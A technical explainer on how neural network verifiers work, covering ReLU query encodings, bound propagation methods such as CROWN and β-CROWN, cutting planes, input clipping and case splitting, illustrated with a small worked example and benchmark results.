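# How neural network verifiers combine search, deduction and proof production

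## What a verifier decides, and the loop most verifiers share

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network will do on a whole set of inputs. Testing covers one input at a time, and a set such as "every image within a small distance of this photograph" has far too many members to test. A verifier works from the network's weights and covers the entire set. The properties it handles are fairly narrow, because most tasks given to networks have no full specification to prove. Albarghouthi (2021) notes in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat. But people can write down particular things that a network should never do, and a verifier can try to determine whether the network ever does them.

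### Queries and answers

Much of the research concerns ReLU networks, which consist of layers of neurons. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias) and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(x, 0). The output layer computes weighted sums without applying ReLU. ReLU has two linear pieces, and the piece a neuron is on is called its phase. An active neuron passes the input of its ReLU through unchanged, while an inactive neuron outputs zero. If every neuron's phase were fixed, the network would be a single linear function, which is easy to analyse, but the phases change with the network's input.

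A query has three parts: a network, a set of allowed inputs and a description of forbidden outputs. The verifier decides whether any allowed input produces a forbidden output. SAT (satisfiable) means that such an input exists, and this input is a counterexample to the property. UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds. Newcomers often find this backwards, since the negative answer is the reassuring one. The specifications used in VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition, define a counterexample, so a property holds when nothing meets the definition, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

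The most common property is local robustness, meaning that small changes to an input make only small changes to the output. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, define it for a network f around a reference input x̂:

for every x, if ‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ε then ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖ ≤ δ,

where ε and δ are small constants and ‖·‖ measures distance. For an image classifier, the query usually allows every image within ε of the original and forbids any output in which a wrong class outranks the right one. The formula fits on one line, but the file that a verifier reads can be much longer. Cordeiro and colleagues give an example with 792 inputs and ten classes that takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the field's standard query language.

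The oldest benchmark in the field comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 GB, a worrying size for certified avionics hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied a prototype replacement, an array of 45 ReLU networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers and takes five inputs, which are the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

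Property 3 of this benchmark requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. The query describes the encounter with an interval for each of the five inputs, and forbids outputs in which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks to which they applied it. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. The team found counterexamples in 35 networks, although the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. A SAT answer therefore means that a network violates the property as written, but a verifier can't determine whether the property was the right one to write.

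### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every UNSAT answer it gives is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches an answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the entrants' descriptions of their own tools, and two of the simpler entries show how a tool can lack either quality. SuperSimple, which its developer built as a baseline, first searches for a counterexample by gradient descent and then tries to prove the property by computing bounds on the outputs. If both attempts fail, it returns "unknown", so its method is sound but incomplete. SobolBox samples the network at many points, improves the most promising ones by optimisation, and reports UNSAT if the range of outputs it has found excludes a violation. It could miss a narrow spike between the samples, so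 its developer describes the UNSAT answers as "high-confidence but unsound".

Albarghouthi's textbook divides verification methods into constraint-based methods, which are complete, and abstraction-based methods, which are approximate. This division still helps in learning the subject, but it no longer separates the tools very well, because most leading verifiers now compute approximate bounds inside a complete search.

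SAT answers are also easier to check than UNSAT answers. A SAT answer comes with an input, so anyone can run the network on it and look at the output. An UNSAT answer is a claim about infinitely many inputs, so running the network can't confirm it. If a bug in the verifier produces a wrong UNSAT answer, it looks the same as a correct one, which is the reason for producing proofs.

### Why the problem is hard

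A neuron is stable if it keeps the same phase for every input under consideration. Stable neurons add no cases for the verifier to check. Each unstable neuron can be in either phase, so n of them allow up to 2ⁿ phase patterns, though in practice there are fewer because no input produces some of the combinations.

Once a pattern fixes every phase, the query becomes a linear program, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities over real variables, often with a linear quantity to maximise or minimise. The equations describe the neurons. The inequalities keep each neuron's input on the side of zero that its phase requires, and they confine the network's inputs and outputs to the values in the query. Each linear program can be solved in polynomial time, but a verifier that went through the patterns one by one might have to solve as many as 2ⁿ of them.

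There is probably no general way around this. The verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and every known algorithm for NP-complete problems takes exponential time in the worst case. Katz and colleagues stated the result in 2017. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) accepted the claim but found flaws in both halves of the proof, and their repairs show fairly clearly what makes the problem hard.

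One half of the proof must show that a SAT answer always has short evidence. The original proof used the counterexample itself as evidence, which can be checked by running the network on the input. But inputs are real numbers, and the proof did not limit how many digits are needed to write them down. Sälzer and Lange instead use the phase pattern, which needs only one choice per neuron. A linear program then determines whether the pattern contains a counterexample. A limit on the number of digits follows as a corollary.

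The other half has to show that verification is at least as hard as 3SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of three-part clauses. The construction gives the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A clause such as "X₀ or X₁ or X₂" becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − x₀ − x₁ − x₂),

which equals 1 if at least one of the three inputs is 1, and 0 if all of them are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 − x. The network adds up its m clauses, and the query demands a total of m. This works as long as the inputs really are 0 or 1, and nothing so far stops an input from being 0.3. The original proof had a small sub-network to exclude such values, but it let them through. Sälzer and Lange replaced it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals zero at x = 0 and at x = 1 and nowhere else, and the query demands that it be zero for every input.

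They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output. It can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons has a fixed limit. The difficulty therefore comes from the number of undecided ReLU phases rather than from depth. Stabilising a neuron removes one of these choices and can in principle halve the remaining work.

Verifiers also typically examine far fewer cases than the worst case allows. A network with 300 ReLU neurons has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable activation patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. When Katz and colleagues ran Reluplex, a verifier that extends the standard simplex algorithm for linear programs with ReLU constraints, Property 3 took 52,080 case splits over all 42 networks, or 1,240 per network on average. They often found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons fixed all the others. Property 1 needed far more work, with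 about 1.5 million splits and four and a half days of total running time for 41 networks, and timeouts on the remaining four.

General-purpose software did badly on these networks at the time. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple queries to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver, with a limit of four hours each. It solved three in about a second each and timed out on the other five. Judging by its logs, it timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The comparison is small and old, but it supports the idea that a dedicated verifier's purpose is to handle the splits well. Ladner and colleagues describe the current ACAS Xu benchmark as 186 queries with 116 seconds allowed for each.

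### Writing a query as linear constraints

To work on a query, a verifier needs it in a form that linear programming can use. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, describe the encoding that their tool shares with Marabou, the verifier on which they built it. Collect all the variables of the query, from the inputs through the hidden neurons to the outputs, in one vector **x**. The query is then ⟨A, l, u, R⟩, with these parts:

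- a matrix A, which holds the linear equations A·**x** = 0;
- vectors l and u of lower and upper bounds, so that l ≤ **x** ≤ u;
- a list R of ReLU constraints, each of the form h = ReLU(b), where b is the value going into the neuron and h the value coming out.

To include a constant such as a bias in A·**x** = 0, the encoding multiplies it by an extra variable whose lower and upper bounds are both 1. The verifier decides whether some **x** satisfies all three parts.

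For each ReLU, the encoding adds an auxiliary variable a = h − b. Since h = max(b, 0) is never smaller than b, the lower bound of a is 0. If the upper bound of a is also 0, then h = b and the neuron is active. If the upper bound of h is 0, the neuron is inactive. A verifier can therefore fix a phase by changing a bound, and the matrix A stays the same throughout the search.

Without R, the remaining constraints form an ordinary linear program. It still allows every behaviour of the network, but it also allows others, because h ≥ 0 and a ≥ 0 prevent h from being smaller than max(b, 0) but not from being larger. A set of linear constraints that allows everything the network can do, and possibly more, is called a relaxation. If the relaxation has no solution, the answer is UNSAT.

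### A running example

A network with three hidden neurons is large enough to show most of what verifiers do. It has one input x, which ranges over [−1, 1], and one output z:

- h₁ = ReLU(x)
- h₂ = ReLU(−x)
- h₃ = ReLU(x + 1)
- z = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + 1

The query is whether z ≥ ¼ is possible. We can check this by hand. ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, and ReLU(x + 1) equals x + 1 on this interval, so z = x − (x + 1) + 1 = 0. Since z is always 0, the correct answer is UNSAT. A verifier has to derive this answer from bounds and case splits.

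In the encoding above, with c as the variable fixed at 1, the equations are:

- x − b₁ = 0
- −x − b₂ = 0
- x + c − b₃ = 0
- h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + c − z = 0
- hᵢ − bᵢ − aᵢ = 0, for i = 1, 2, 3

The bounds are −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, c = 1, hᵢ ≥ 0, aᵢ ≥ 0 and z ≥ ¼. R contains the three constraints hᵢ = ReLU(bᵢ). There are seven equations over twelve variables.

### The loop

Verifiers differ a great deal in their machinery, but many of them run the same loop around it. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, an anonymous conference submission from 2025, finds it in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum and Marabou, among others, under the name "branch and bound". The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at the start holds one entry, the whole query with no phase fixed. Then it repeats these steps:

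1. Take a case from the list and deduce: compute bounds on what the network can output in this case. If the bounds rule out every forbidden output, the case is closed. Such a case is a leaf.
2. If the bounds leave room for a forbidden output, look for a counterexample. Any candidate has to go through the real network, because an input may violate the property in the relaxation and not in the network itself. If the real output is forbidden, stop and answer SAT.
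3. Otherwise split. Choose an unstable neuron and put two new cases on the list, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. Some tools cut the input set into pieces instead.

If the list becomes empty, the verifier returns UNSAT. This is correct because the two halves of a split cover the case they came from, so any counterexample would lie in some leaf, and deduction has ruled out every leaf. If the splits are on phases, the loop must also end, because a network has finitely many neurons and a case that fixes every phase leaves only a linear program, which the verifier can solve exactly.

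The submission gives an example with four hidden neurons, in which the verifier must prove that output y₁ always exceeds output y₂. The first round of deduction fails, so the verifier splits on neuron v₄. Deduction succeeds with v₄ inactive but fails with v₄ active, so the verifier splits the active case on v₂. Deduction then succeeds with v₂ inactive, while the case with v₂ active needs one more split, on v₁, after which deduction succeeds in both halves. The four resulting leaves cover all 16 activation patterns of the four neurons, with eight of them in the first leaf.

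The saving comes from that leaf. Every verifier designer has to balance the quality of the bounds against the time needed to compute them. Better bounds take longer, but they close cases higher in the tree, where each case covers more patterns. Designers also have to decide when to search for counterexamples. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, tries a fixed number of sampled inputs before it computes any bounds, which helps if the property is false and wastes a little time if it is true.

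### The main tools

The table lists the choices that six verifiers make. Two of these choices, zonotopes and star sets, represent sets of values as geometric shapes. Zonotopes are symmetric, and propagating them through a linear layer takes little compute. Star sets are more precise but need linear programming. "None described" means that the team's entry for VNN-COMP 2026 mentions no proofs. The tool may still be able to produce them, and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* reports extending two existing verifiers to do so.

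| Tool | How it searches | How it deduces | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | Splits on ReLU phases | Linear programming and bound tightening | A tree of the splits, with an arithmetic refutation at each leaf |
| α,β-CROWN | Branch and bound on neurons or inputs | Linear bounds passed through the layers on a GPU and tightened by gradient ascent | None described |
| NeuralSAT | Search over phases in the style of a SAT solver, with clauses learned from failed cases | Bounds from an abstraction of the network, and linear programming | None described |
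| nnenum | Splits on ReLU phases | Star sets, at several levels of precision | None described |
| CORA | Splits inputs and neurons together | Zonotopes on a GPU, with repeated narrowing of the region that could be unsafe | None described |
| PICID | The SAT solver CaDiCaL chooses phases and learns clauses from refutations | Marabou, called by the SAT solver | A complete UNSAT proof in Alethe, a standard format with its own checker |

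Four of the six tools (all but Marabou and PICID) entered the 2026 edition of VNN-COMP, a competition held every year since 2020. That year, the organisers ran the tools themselves on rented cloud machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each query.

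## Deduction: ruling out a whole region at once

Deduction has to bound a network's outputs tightly enough to exclude every forbidden one. In the running example, that means showing that z stays below ¼. The true maximum is 0, so an upper bound can be off by almost ¼ and still do the job. (Most papers set the task up the other way round and look for a positive lower bound, which comes to the same thing after a change of sign.)

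### Intervals

Interval propagation is the method that needs the least computation, about as much as running the network twice. It works forward from the inputs, computing a lower and an upper bound for every neuron. The value going into a neuron is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. To find the sum's upper bound u, the method uses the upper bounds of outputs with positive weights and the lower bounds of outputs with negative weights. It does the opposite to find the lower bound l. ReLU then turns [l, u] into [max(l, 0), max(u, 0)].

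In the example, x lies in [−1, 1], so b₁ and b₂ lie in [−1, 1] and b₃ = x + 1 lies in [0, 2]. This already shows that neuron 3 is stable and active. The outputs h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 1] and h₃ lies in [0, 2], which gives

z = h₁ − h₂ − h₃ + 1 ≤ 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2.

That is far too loose. Reaching z = 2 would require both h₁ = 1, which happens only at x = 1, and h₃ = 0, which happens only at x = −1. Intervals don't record which values can occur together, and the error grows from layer to layer because each layer's bounds are computed from the loose bounds of the one before.

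### The triangle relaxation

A better method keeps all the linear equations and loosens only the ReLUs. Stable neurons need no loosening, since h = b or h = 0. For an unstable neuron with l < 0 < u, the relaxation uses three inequalities:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ b
- h ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)

The last one is the straight line from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u). Together the three enclose a triangle whose two lower sides are the graph of ReLU. The triangle is tallest at b = 0, where it allows h to be as large as −ul/(u − l) although the true value is 0. Narrower bounds on b therefore give a thinner triangle, and if either bound reaches zero, the triangle collapses onto the graph of ReLU.

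For neuron 1 of the example, l = −1 and u = 1, so h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. Since h₃ = x + 1, the output simplifies to z = h₁ − h₂ − x. A linear programming solver makes z as large as it can by putting h₁ on the upper line and h₂ on its lowest permitted value, max(0, −x). The result is

z ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, −x) − x,

which peaks at x = 0 with z = ½. Without the sloping line, and with only the interval bound h₁ ≤ 1, the linear program would give z ≤ 1. So the triangle helps a lot, but it still doesn't refute z ≥ ¼. The solution it finds is spurious: it has h₁ = ½ at x = 0, where the real neuron outputs 0.

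This method requires solving a linear program with variables for every neuron in the network. The formula also uses a lower bound l and an upper bound u for each hidden neuron, and computing the tightest bounds takes two more linear programs per neuron. Verifiers usually get l and u from a method that takes less computation.

### Simplex, and bounds that fix phases

Reluplex and Marabou solve their linear programs with the simplex algorithm. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable, and these values always satisfy the equations. It writes some variables, called "basic", as weighted sums of the others and stores each sum as a row of a table. If a basic variable lies outside its bounds, the algorithm moves another variable in its row to bring it back, and the two then exchange roles, which is called a pivot. If no variable in the row has room to move in the direction that would help,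 that row alone proves that the linear program has no solution. The Farkas vectors described in a later section are built from the multipliers that produced this row.

In Reluplex, Katz and colleagues added a repair step for the ReLUs. Once all the bounds hold, a neuron's h may still differ from ReLU(b). Reluplex then changes either h or b so that h = ReLU(b), and continues with simplex. It splits the case only if the same neuron keeps needing repair.

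A verifier can also use the rows to derive new bounds from old ones. Take the output equation of the example, written as h₃ = h₁ − h₂ + 1 − z. In a counterexample z is at least ¼, and the intervals give h₁ ≤ 1 and h₂ ≥ 0, so h₃ ≤ 7/4. Neuron 3 is active, which means h₃ = x + 1, so x ≤ ¾. Then h₁ ≤ ¾ as well, and the same equation gives h₃ ≤ 3/2 and x ≤ ½. Each round lowers the limit on x by another ¼. After four rounds x ≤ 0, so neuron 1 must be inactive and neuron 2 must be active. Every phase is now fixed, and the remaining linear program forces z = 0, so the query is UNSAT and no case split was needed.

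This worked because the rounds started from the forbidden output and ruled out inputs that could not produce it, whereas the two earlier calculations bounded z over all inputs. It can also be very slow. If the query had been z ≥ 1/1000, each round would have lowered the limit on x by only 1/1000, and fixing the phases would have taken a thousand rounds. One split on neuron 1 fixes them immediately in both halves.

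A verifier can also tighten bounds by solving linear programs for the hidden neurons. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*, work through a network with four hidden neurons in which output y₀ must always exceed output y₁. Their tool, VeriStable, extends NeuralSAT. It first computes bounds that take little computation, which place one neuron's input in [−0.16, 0.9]. Linear programming narrows this range to [0, 0.9], so the neuron is active and the search never has to split on it. The lowest possible y₀ minus the highest possible y₁ rises from −0.1663 to −0.0942. This difference must be positive to prove the property, so the verifier still splits, and one of the two halves is then verified with a difference of 0.0001. VeriStable solved 12 times as many problems as NeuralSAT, although parallel search and restarts also contributed.

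### Passing lines backwards

CROWN and DeepPoly avoid the linear programming solver. They bound each unstable neuron with one line from above and one from below. The upper line is the top side of the triangle, and the lower line is h = αb, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

The computation starts at the output, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer. To get an upper bound, it replaces each h that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each h that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. The result is a linear expression in the values going into that layer. Those values are weighted sums of the layer before, so the replacement can be repeated until only the network's inputs remain. A linear expression is easy to maximise over a box of inputs, because each input can be set separately to whichever end of its range makes the expression larger.

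In the example, h₁ has a positive coefficient and h₂ a negative one. Substituting h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h₂ ≥ −αx into z = h₁ − h₂ − x gives

z ≤ ½ + (α − ½)x, which is at most ½ + |α − ½| on [−1, 1].

The bound is 1 when α = 0 or α = 1, and ½ when α = ½, the same as the linear program's bound.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) sorts older methods by how they choose the slope of the lower line. Fast-Lin and DeepZ give it the same slope as the upper line, which produces zonotopes. CROWN and DeepPoly drop this restriction and get better verification results, even though the restricted slope is ideal in this small example.

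*Fast and Complete* (2020) uses a method called α-CROWN, which adjusts the bounds by gradient steps, as in training a network. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop after a few steps and lose only some precision. The paper reports speedups of up to five times over the best verifiers of its day.

Backward propagation also needs l and u for the hidden neurons. It can compute them by treating each hidden neuron as the output, but this takes many more passes than the single pass for z.

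### Bringing the splits in

A case split restricts the inputs, but plain CROWN can't make full use of the restriction. Suppose a verifier splits the example on neuron 2 and takes the active half. Then h₂ = −x and z = h₁, so CROWN computes z ≤ ½ + x/2. The maximum of this bound over [−1, 1] is 1, at x = 1, which is worse than the ½ from before the split. But neuron 2 is active only if x ≤ 0, so CROWN has maximised over inputs that don't belong to the case.

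Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, repair this with Lagrange multipliers, a standard way of moving a constraint into the quantity that one is optimising. In the active half −x ≥ 0, so adding β·(−x) for any β ≥ 0 can't lower the expression at an input that belongs to the case. The bound stays valid and becomes

z ≤ ½ + (½ − β)x, which is at most ½ + |½ − β| on [−1, 1].

At β = ½ this is ½. In a deeper network, each split neuron adds one such term when the backward pass reaches its layer. The verifier improves all the α and β values together by gradient steps. Setting every β to zero gives CROWN again.

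Wang and colleagues prove that with the best α and β, and with l and u held fixed, the bound equals the optimum of the triangle linear program with the splits included, so in principle the method can match an LP solver. It also detects combinations of phases that no input can produce, because for those combinations the multipliers can improve the bound without limit. Plain CROWN misses such combinations, so a search built on it must fall back on an LP solver to be complete.

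### Why the GPU matters

A backward pass is the same sequence of matrix multiplications for every case, so a GPU can run it on a large batch of cases at once. In simplex, each pivot depends on the result of the previous one, and different cases need different pivots, so there is little of the uniform work that GPUs are good at.

The difference affects how quickly a verifier gets through cases. Wang and colleagues used the oval20 benchmark, which has 100 queries for each of three image classifiers, with a limit of one hour per query. On the "Base" network, BaBSR, an older verifier that calls an LP solver, handled about one case every 2.3 seconds. A verifier that combined BaBSR's rule for choosing splits with β-CROWN's bounds handled about 2,250 cases a second. Hardware accounts for part of the gap, since BaBSR's figures come from its developers' own runs on a CPU, but the ability to use better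 hardware is a main advantage of β-CROWN's bounds.

*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) more directly compares two ways to tighten bounds inside one verifier. Gurobi's simplex took 2.47 seconds per round, even when stopped after ten iterations. The paper's own GPU procedure took 0.0028 seconds, making it about 880 times faster, and the average errors were similar (0.00085 and 0.0007).

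### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019 there were many methods of this kind, each giving slightly better bounds than the last. Salman and colleagues described a general framework in which a verifier relaxes each nonlinear layer separately, and showed that it covers all the LP-based methods they knew of. For a single ReLU with bounds l and u, the triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains every true pair (b, h), so no method in the framework can beat the triangle linear program with the best available l and u. This limit is called the convex relaxation barrier, and it also applies to methods that work on the dual problem, such as multiplier methods, which can at best reach the same value.

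They then measured how much it matters by solving the linear programs exactly for every neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes. One network had two hidden layers of 100 neurons and was trained on adversarial examples to classify handwritten digits. Its robust error is the share of test images that some small permitted change would make it misclassify. A gradient-based attack succeeded on 15.86% of the images, and an exact solver, given an hour per image, showed that the robust error was between 16.25% and 34.37%. The fast relaxation could only prove that it was at most 71.34%. The best possible layer-by-layer relaxation lowered this bound by about ten percentage points, to 61.59%, which left most of the gap to the true figure.

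The barrier is much less of a problem for networks trained with verification in mind. For a network of the same size trained to minimise a relaxed bound, the exact robust error was 14.45%, and the best relaxation gave an upper bound of 17.24%. How a network was trained can therefore matter more than which relaxation the verifier uses.

In the running example, the triangle relaxation loses precision because it constrains each neuron separately. At x = 0 it allows h₁ = ½ and h₂ = 0, since each value satisfies its own neuron's triangle. But h₁ − h₂ = x for every real input. Adding this equation, which involves both neurons, gives z = x − x = 0 and settles the query. Splitting also settles it, because it replaces the triangles with exact ReLUs.

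Splitting and multi-neuron constraints are the usual ways past the barrier, but a tighter relaxation for single neurons can also work. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents one, and its fast propagation algorithm surpasses the best that any method limited by the barrier can achieve. The relaxation is tighter because it treats the ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it, while the triangle relaxation uses only the total. This wouldn't help in the example, where each hidden neuron has just one input. The earlier bound-tightening rounds also got past the barrier, since they kept shrinking the region to inputs that might still violate the property. No relaxation that is fast to compute can settle every query, because the tightest possible relaxation of a whole network is as hard to compute as the original verification problem.

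### Exact encodings and cutting planes

The exact version of the triangle linear program uses one extra variable p for each unstable neuron, equal to 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. The constraints are h ≥ 0 and h ≥ b, as before, together with

h ≤ u·p and h ≤ b − l(1 − p).

The constraints force h = b when p = 1 and h = 0 when p = 0. A problem that mixes whole-number and real variables like this is a mixed-integer program (MIP), which general-purpose solvers such as Gurobi and CPLEX can solve exactly. If p may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle.

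MIP solvers use cutting planes, which early neural network verifiers lacked. A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that removes part of the relaxation but no solution with whole-number p. The equation h₁ − h₂ = x from the example would qualify. In *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) noticed that a MIP solver could fairly quickly solve some queries on which the leading verifiers timed out, sometimes with no splitting. The solver had found cuts that linked neurons in several layers.

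Their method, GCP-CROWN, adds such cuts to backward propagation. A cut can involve the input, output and phase variable of any neuron in any layer. Each cut gets its own multiplier, as each split does in β-CROWN, and gradient steps adjust the multipliers. CPLEX generates the cuts on the CPU, with its own splitting switched off, while the GPU continues the search. It derives them for the whole query, so they remain valid in every case. The search takes the easiest cases first, leaving the hard ones until stronger cuts are available.

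The table gives averages per query for the oval20 "Base" network. BaBSR and *Fast and Complete* are figures that their own developers reported.

| Method | Source of the bounds | Time | Cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | LP solver | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| *Fast and Complete* | Backward propagation without split constraints | 695 s | 119,523 | 17% |
| β-CROWN, BaBSR's splitting rule | Backward propagation with split constraints | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
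| β-CROWN, newer splitting rule | Backward propagation with split constraints | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |
| MIP solver | Exact encoding, with l and u from α-CROWN | 336 s | 8,523 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | Backward propagation with splits and cuts | 4 s | 2,581 | 0% |

The cuts reduced the number of cases by a factor of about 80 and the time by about 30, compared with β-CROWN using the same newer splitting rule as GCP-CROWN. On the "Deep" network of the same benchmark, they made little difference. The average time fell from 5.7 to 3.9 seconds, but the number of cases rose from 41 to 111. Cuts help on queries that would otherwise need a large search, and β-CROWN already finished the Deep queries quickly.

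On a residual network from the 2021 competition, the MIP solver alone verified 46 of 72 properties, compared with 58 for that year's α,β-CROWN and 63 for GCP-CROWN. This is a respectable result, but the solver scales badly. Tools tend to match the method to the query. In the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues collected for the 2025 competition, the α,β-CROWN team reports using the exact encoding for smaller networks. NNV first tries a coarse approximation, then a more precise one, and runs an exact analysis only if both fail and the network is small enough.

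### Clip-and-Verify

All these methods depend on the bounds l and u for the hidden neurons, which often become out of date during a search. β-CROWN can in theory tighten them in every case, and Wang and colleagues describe how to optimise them jointly with the final bound. Zhou and colleagues say this takes too much computation in practice, because hidden neurons outnumber outputs by orders of magnitude. Existing implementations therefore compute l and u once at the start and keep them. On one network with three hidden layers, a full recomputation took 10 seconds per case.

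In the active half of the split on neuron 2, β-CROWN proved only z ≤ ½, even with β at its best value, because it still used the old range [−1, 1] for neuron 1. But x ≤ 0 in this half, so neuron 1 is inactive and z = h₁ = 0. The verifier can close the case by updating one bound.

Clip-and-Verify makes such updates cheap. Its raw material is linear constraints on the inputs that backward propagation has already produced. Some come from splits, since the lines for a split neuron show which inputs could put it in the chosen phase. Others come from the output. In the example, α = 0 gives z ≤ ½ − x/2, so an input can violate the property only if x ≤ ½, and the verifier can discard everything above ½. (The slope α = ½ gives the better bound on z but a flat line, which removes nothing.)

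Zhou and colleagues use these constraints in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the box of inputs. Suppose the constraint is a·x + c ≤ 0 and the box has centre x̂ and half-widths ε. For each input i with aᵢ > 0, the new upper limit is

xᵢ ≤ (−c − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (aⱼx̂ⱼ − |aⱼ|εⱼ)) / aᵢ,

which is the largest xᵢ that the constraint permits when all the other inputs take their most favourable values. If aᵢ < 0, the same expression is a lower limit. The verifier then takes the linear bounds it has stored for each hidden neuron and evaluates them again on the smaller box. For the network that needed 10 seconds per case, this takes 0.3 seconds.

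Complete clipping works on one neuron at a time and keeps the exact cut-off region instead of a box around it. To find the lowest value of a neuron's linear bound a·x + c on the inputs that satisfy g·x + d ≤ 0, it solves

max over β ≥ 0 of (a + βg)·x̂ − Σⱼ |(a + βg)ⱼ| εⱼ + c + βd.

The only unknown is β, however many inputs the network has. As β grows, the expression rises to a peak and then falls in straight segments, bending only where a component of a + βg changes sign. The algorithm sorts these bend points and picks the one at the peak. If there are several constraints, it optimises their multipliers in turn. The algorithm gives a tighter result than the box but has to run separately for each neuron, so the verifier applies it only to the neurons that seem likely to matter most.

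Zhou and colleagues tested both methods in α,β-CROWN. The next table covers three benchmarks on which the verifier splits the inputs rather than the neurons: ACAS Xu, neural controllers (lsnc), and networks for use in computer systems (nn4sys). Times are totals over the verified queries. The relaxed version in the table clips after each split, so each half gets its own box.

| Benchmark | No clipping | Relaxed clipping | Complete clipping |
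|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 7.15 million cases, 281 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 1.53 million, 169 s |
| lsnc | 142.3 million cases, 115 s | 66.4 million, 98 s | 5.3 million, 84 s |
| nn4sys | 4.44 million cases, 1,581 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

Clipping cut the number of cases on lsnc by 96%, but the time by only 27%. On nn4sys, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took 80% longer. The times without clipping seem to be the tool's figures from the 2024 competition, perhaps on different hardware, so it is safer to compare the two clipping columns with each other. Clipping solved only one more query on ACAS Xu and no more on the other two benchmarks.

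The extra precision helped far more on harder problems. Zhou and colleagues gave the verifier three days to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated quadrotor stable. It timed out without clipping, finished in 58 hours with relaxed clipping, and finished in 22 hours with complete clipping. When they enlarged the region of starting states, it finished only with complete clipping, after 29 hours and more than a billion cases.

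The gains were smaller but fairly consistent on image classifiers, where the verifier splits on neurons. In these tests, the β-CROWN baseline ran on the same machines. Complete clipping raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 126 on the cifar100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on tinyimagenet. Combining it with BICCOS, which adds cuts learned from refuted cases, raised the totals to 131 and 144. Attacks and other checks showed that no verifier could prove more than 168 properties on cifar100 or 157 on tinyimagenet.

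## Search: dividing what deduction leaves open

When deduction can't settle a case, the verifier splits it and tries again on the parts. The splits form a tree with the whole query at its root. When a search finishes with UNSAT, every leaf is a refuted case. The tree can grow exponentially, so verifiers tighten their bounds after each split to limit this growth, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) explains.

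In the running example, the triangle relaxation proved only z ≤ ½, which doesn't exclude z ≥ ¼. Neuron 3 is always active, so z = h₁ − h₂ − x. Suppose the verifier now splits on neuron 1:

- If neuron 1 is active, then h₁ = x and z = −h₂. Since h₂ ≥ 0, z ≤ 0.
- If neuron 1 is inactive, then h₁ = 0 and z = −h₂ − x. The relaxation requires h₂ ≥ −x, so again z ≤ 0.

Both subqueries are leaves, and the verifier returns UNSAT after a single split, without needing a new range for neuron 2. Splitting on neuron 2 instead would have taken more work, because the verifier would then have had to update neuron 1's range or split again.

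### Splitting phases or splitting inputs

A verifier can also cut the set of allowed inputs. Cutting [−1, 1] at the midpoint gives the same two halves as before, because neurons 1 and 2 both happen to change phase at x = 0. If x ranged over [−1, 2] instead, the verifier would cut at ½. On [½, 2] every neuron is stable and z = 0. On [−1, ½] the triangle gives z ≤ ⅓, which is still too high, so the verifier cuts again at −¼. Every neuron is stable on [−1, −¼]. Neurons 1 and 2 are still unstable on [−¼, ½], but their smaller triangles give z ≤ ⅙, which is low enough.

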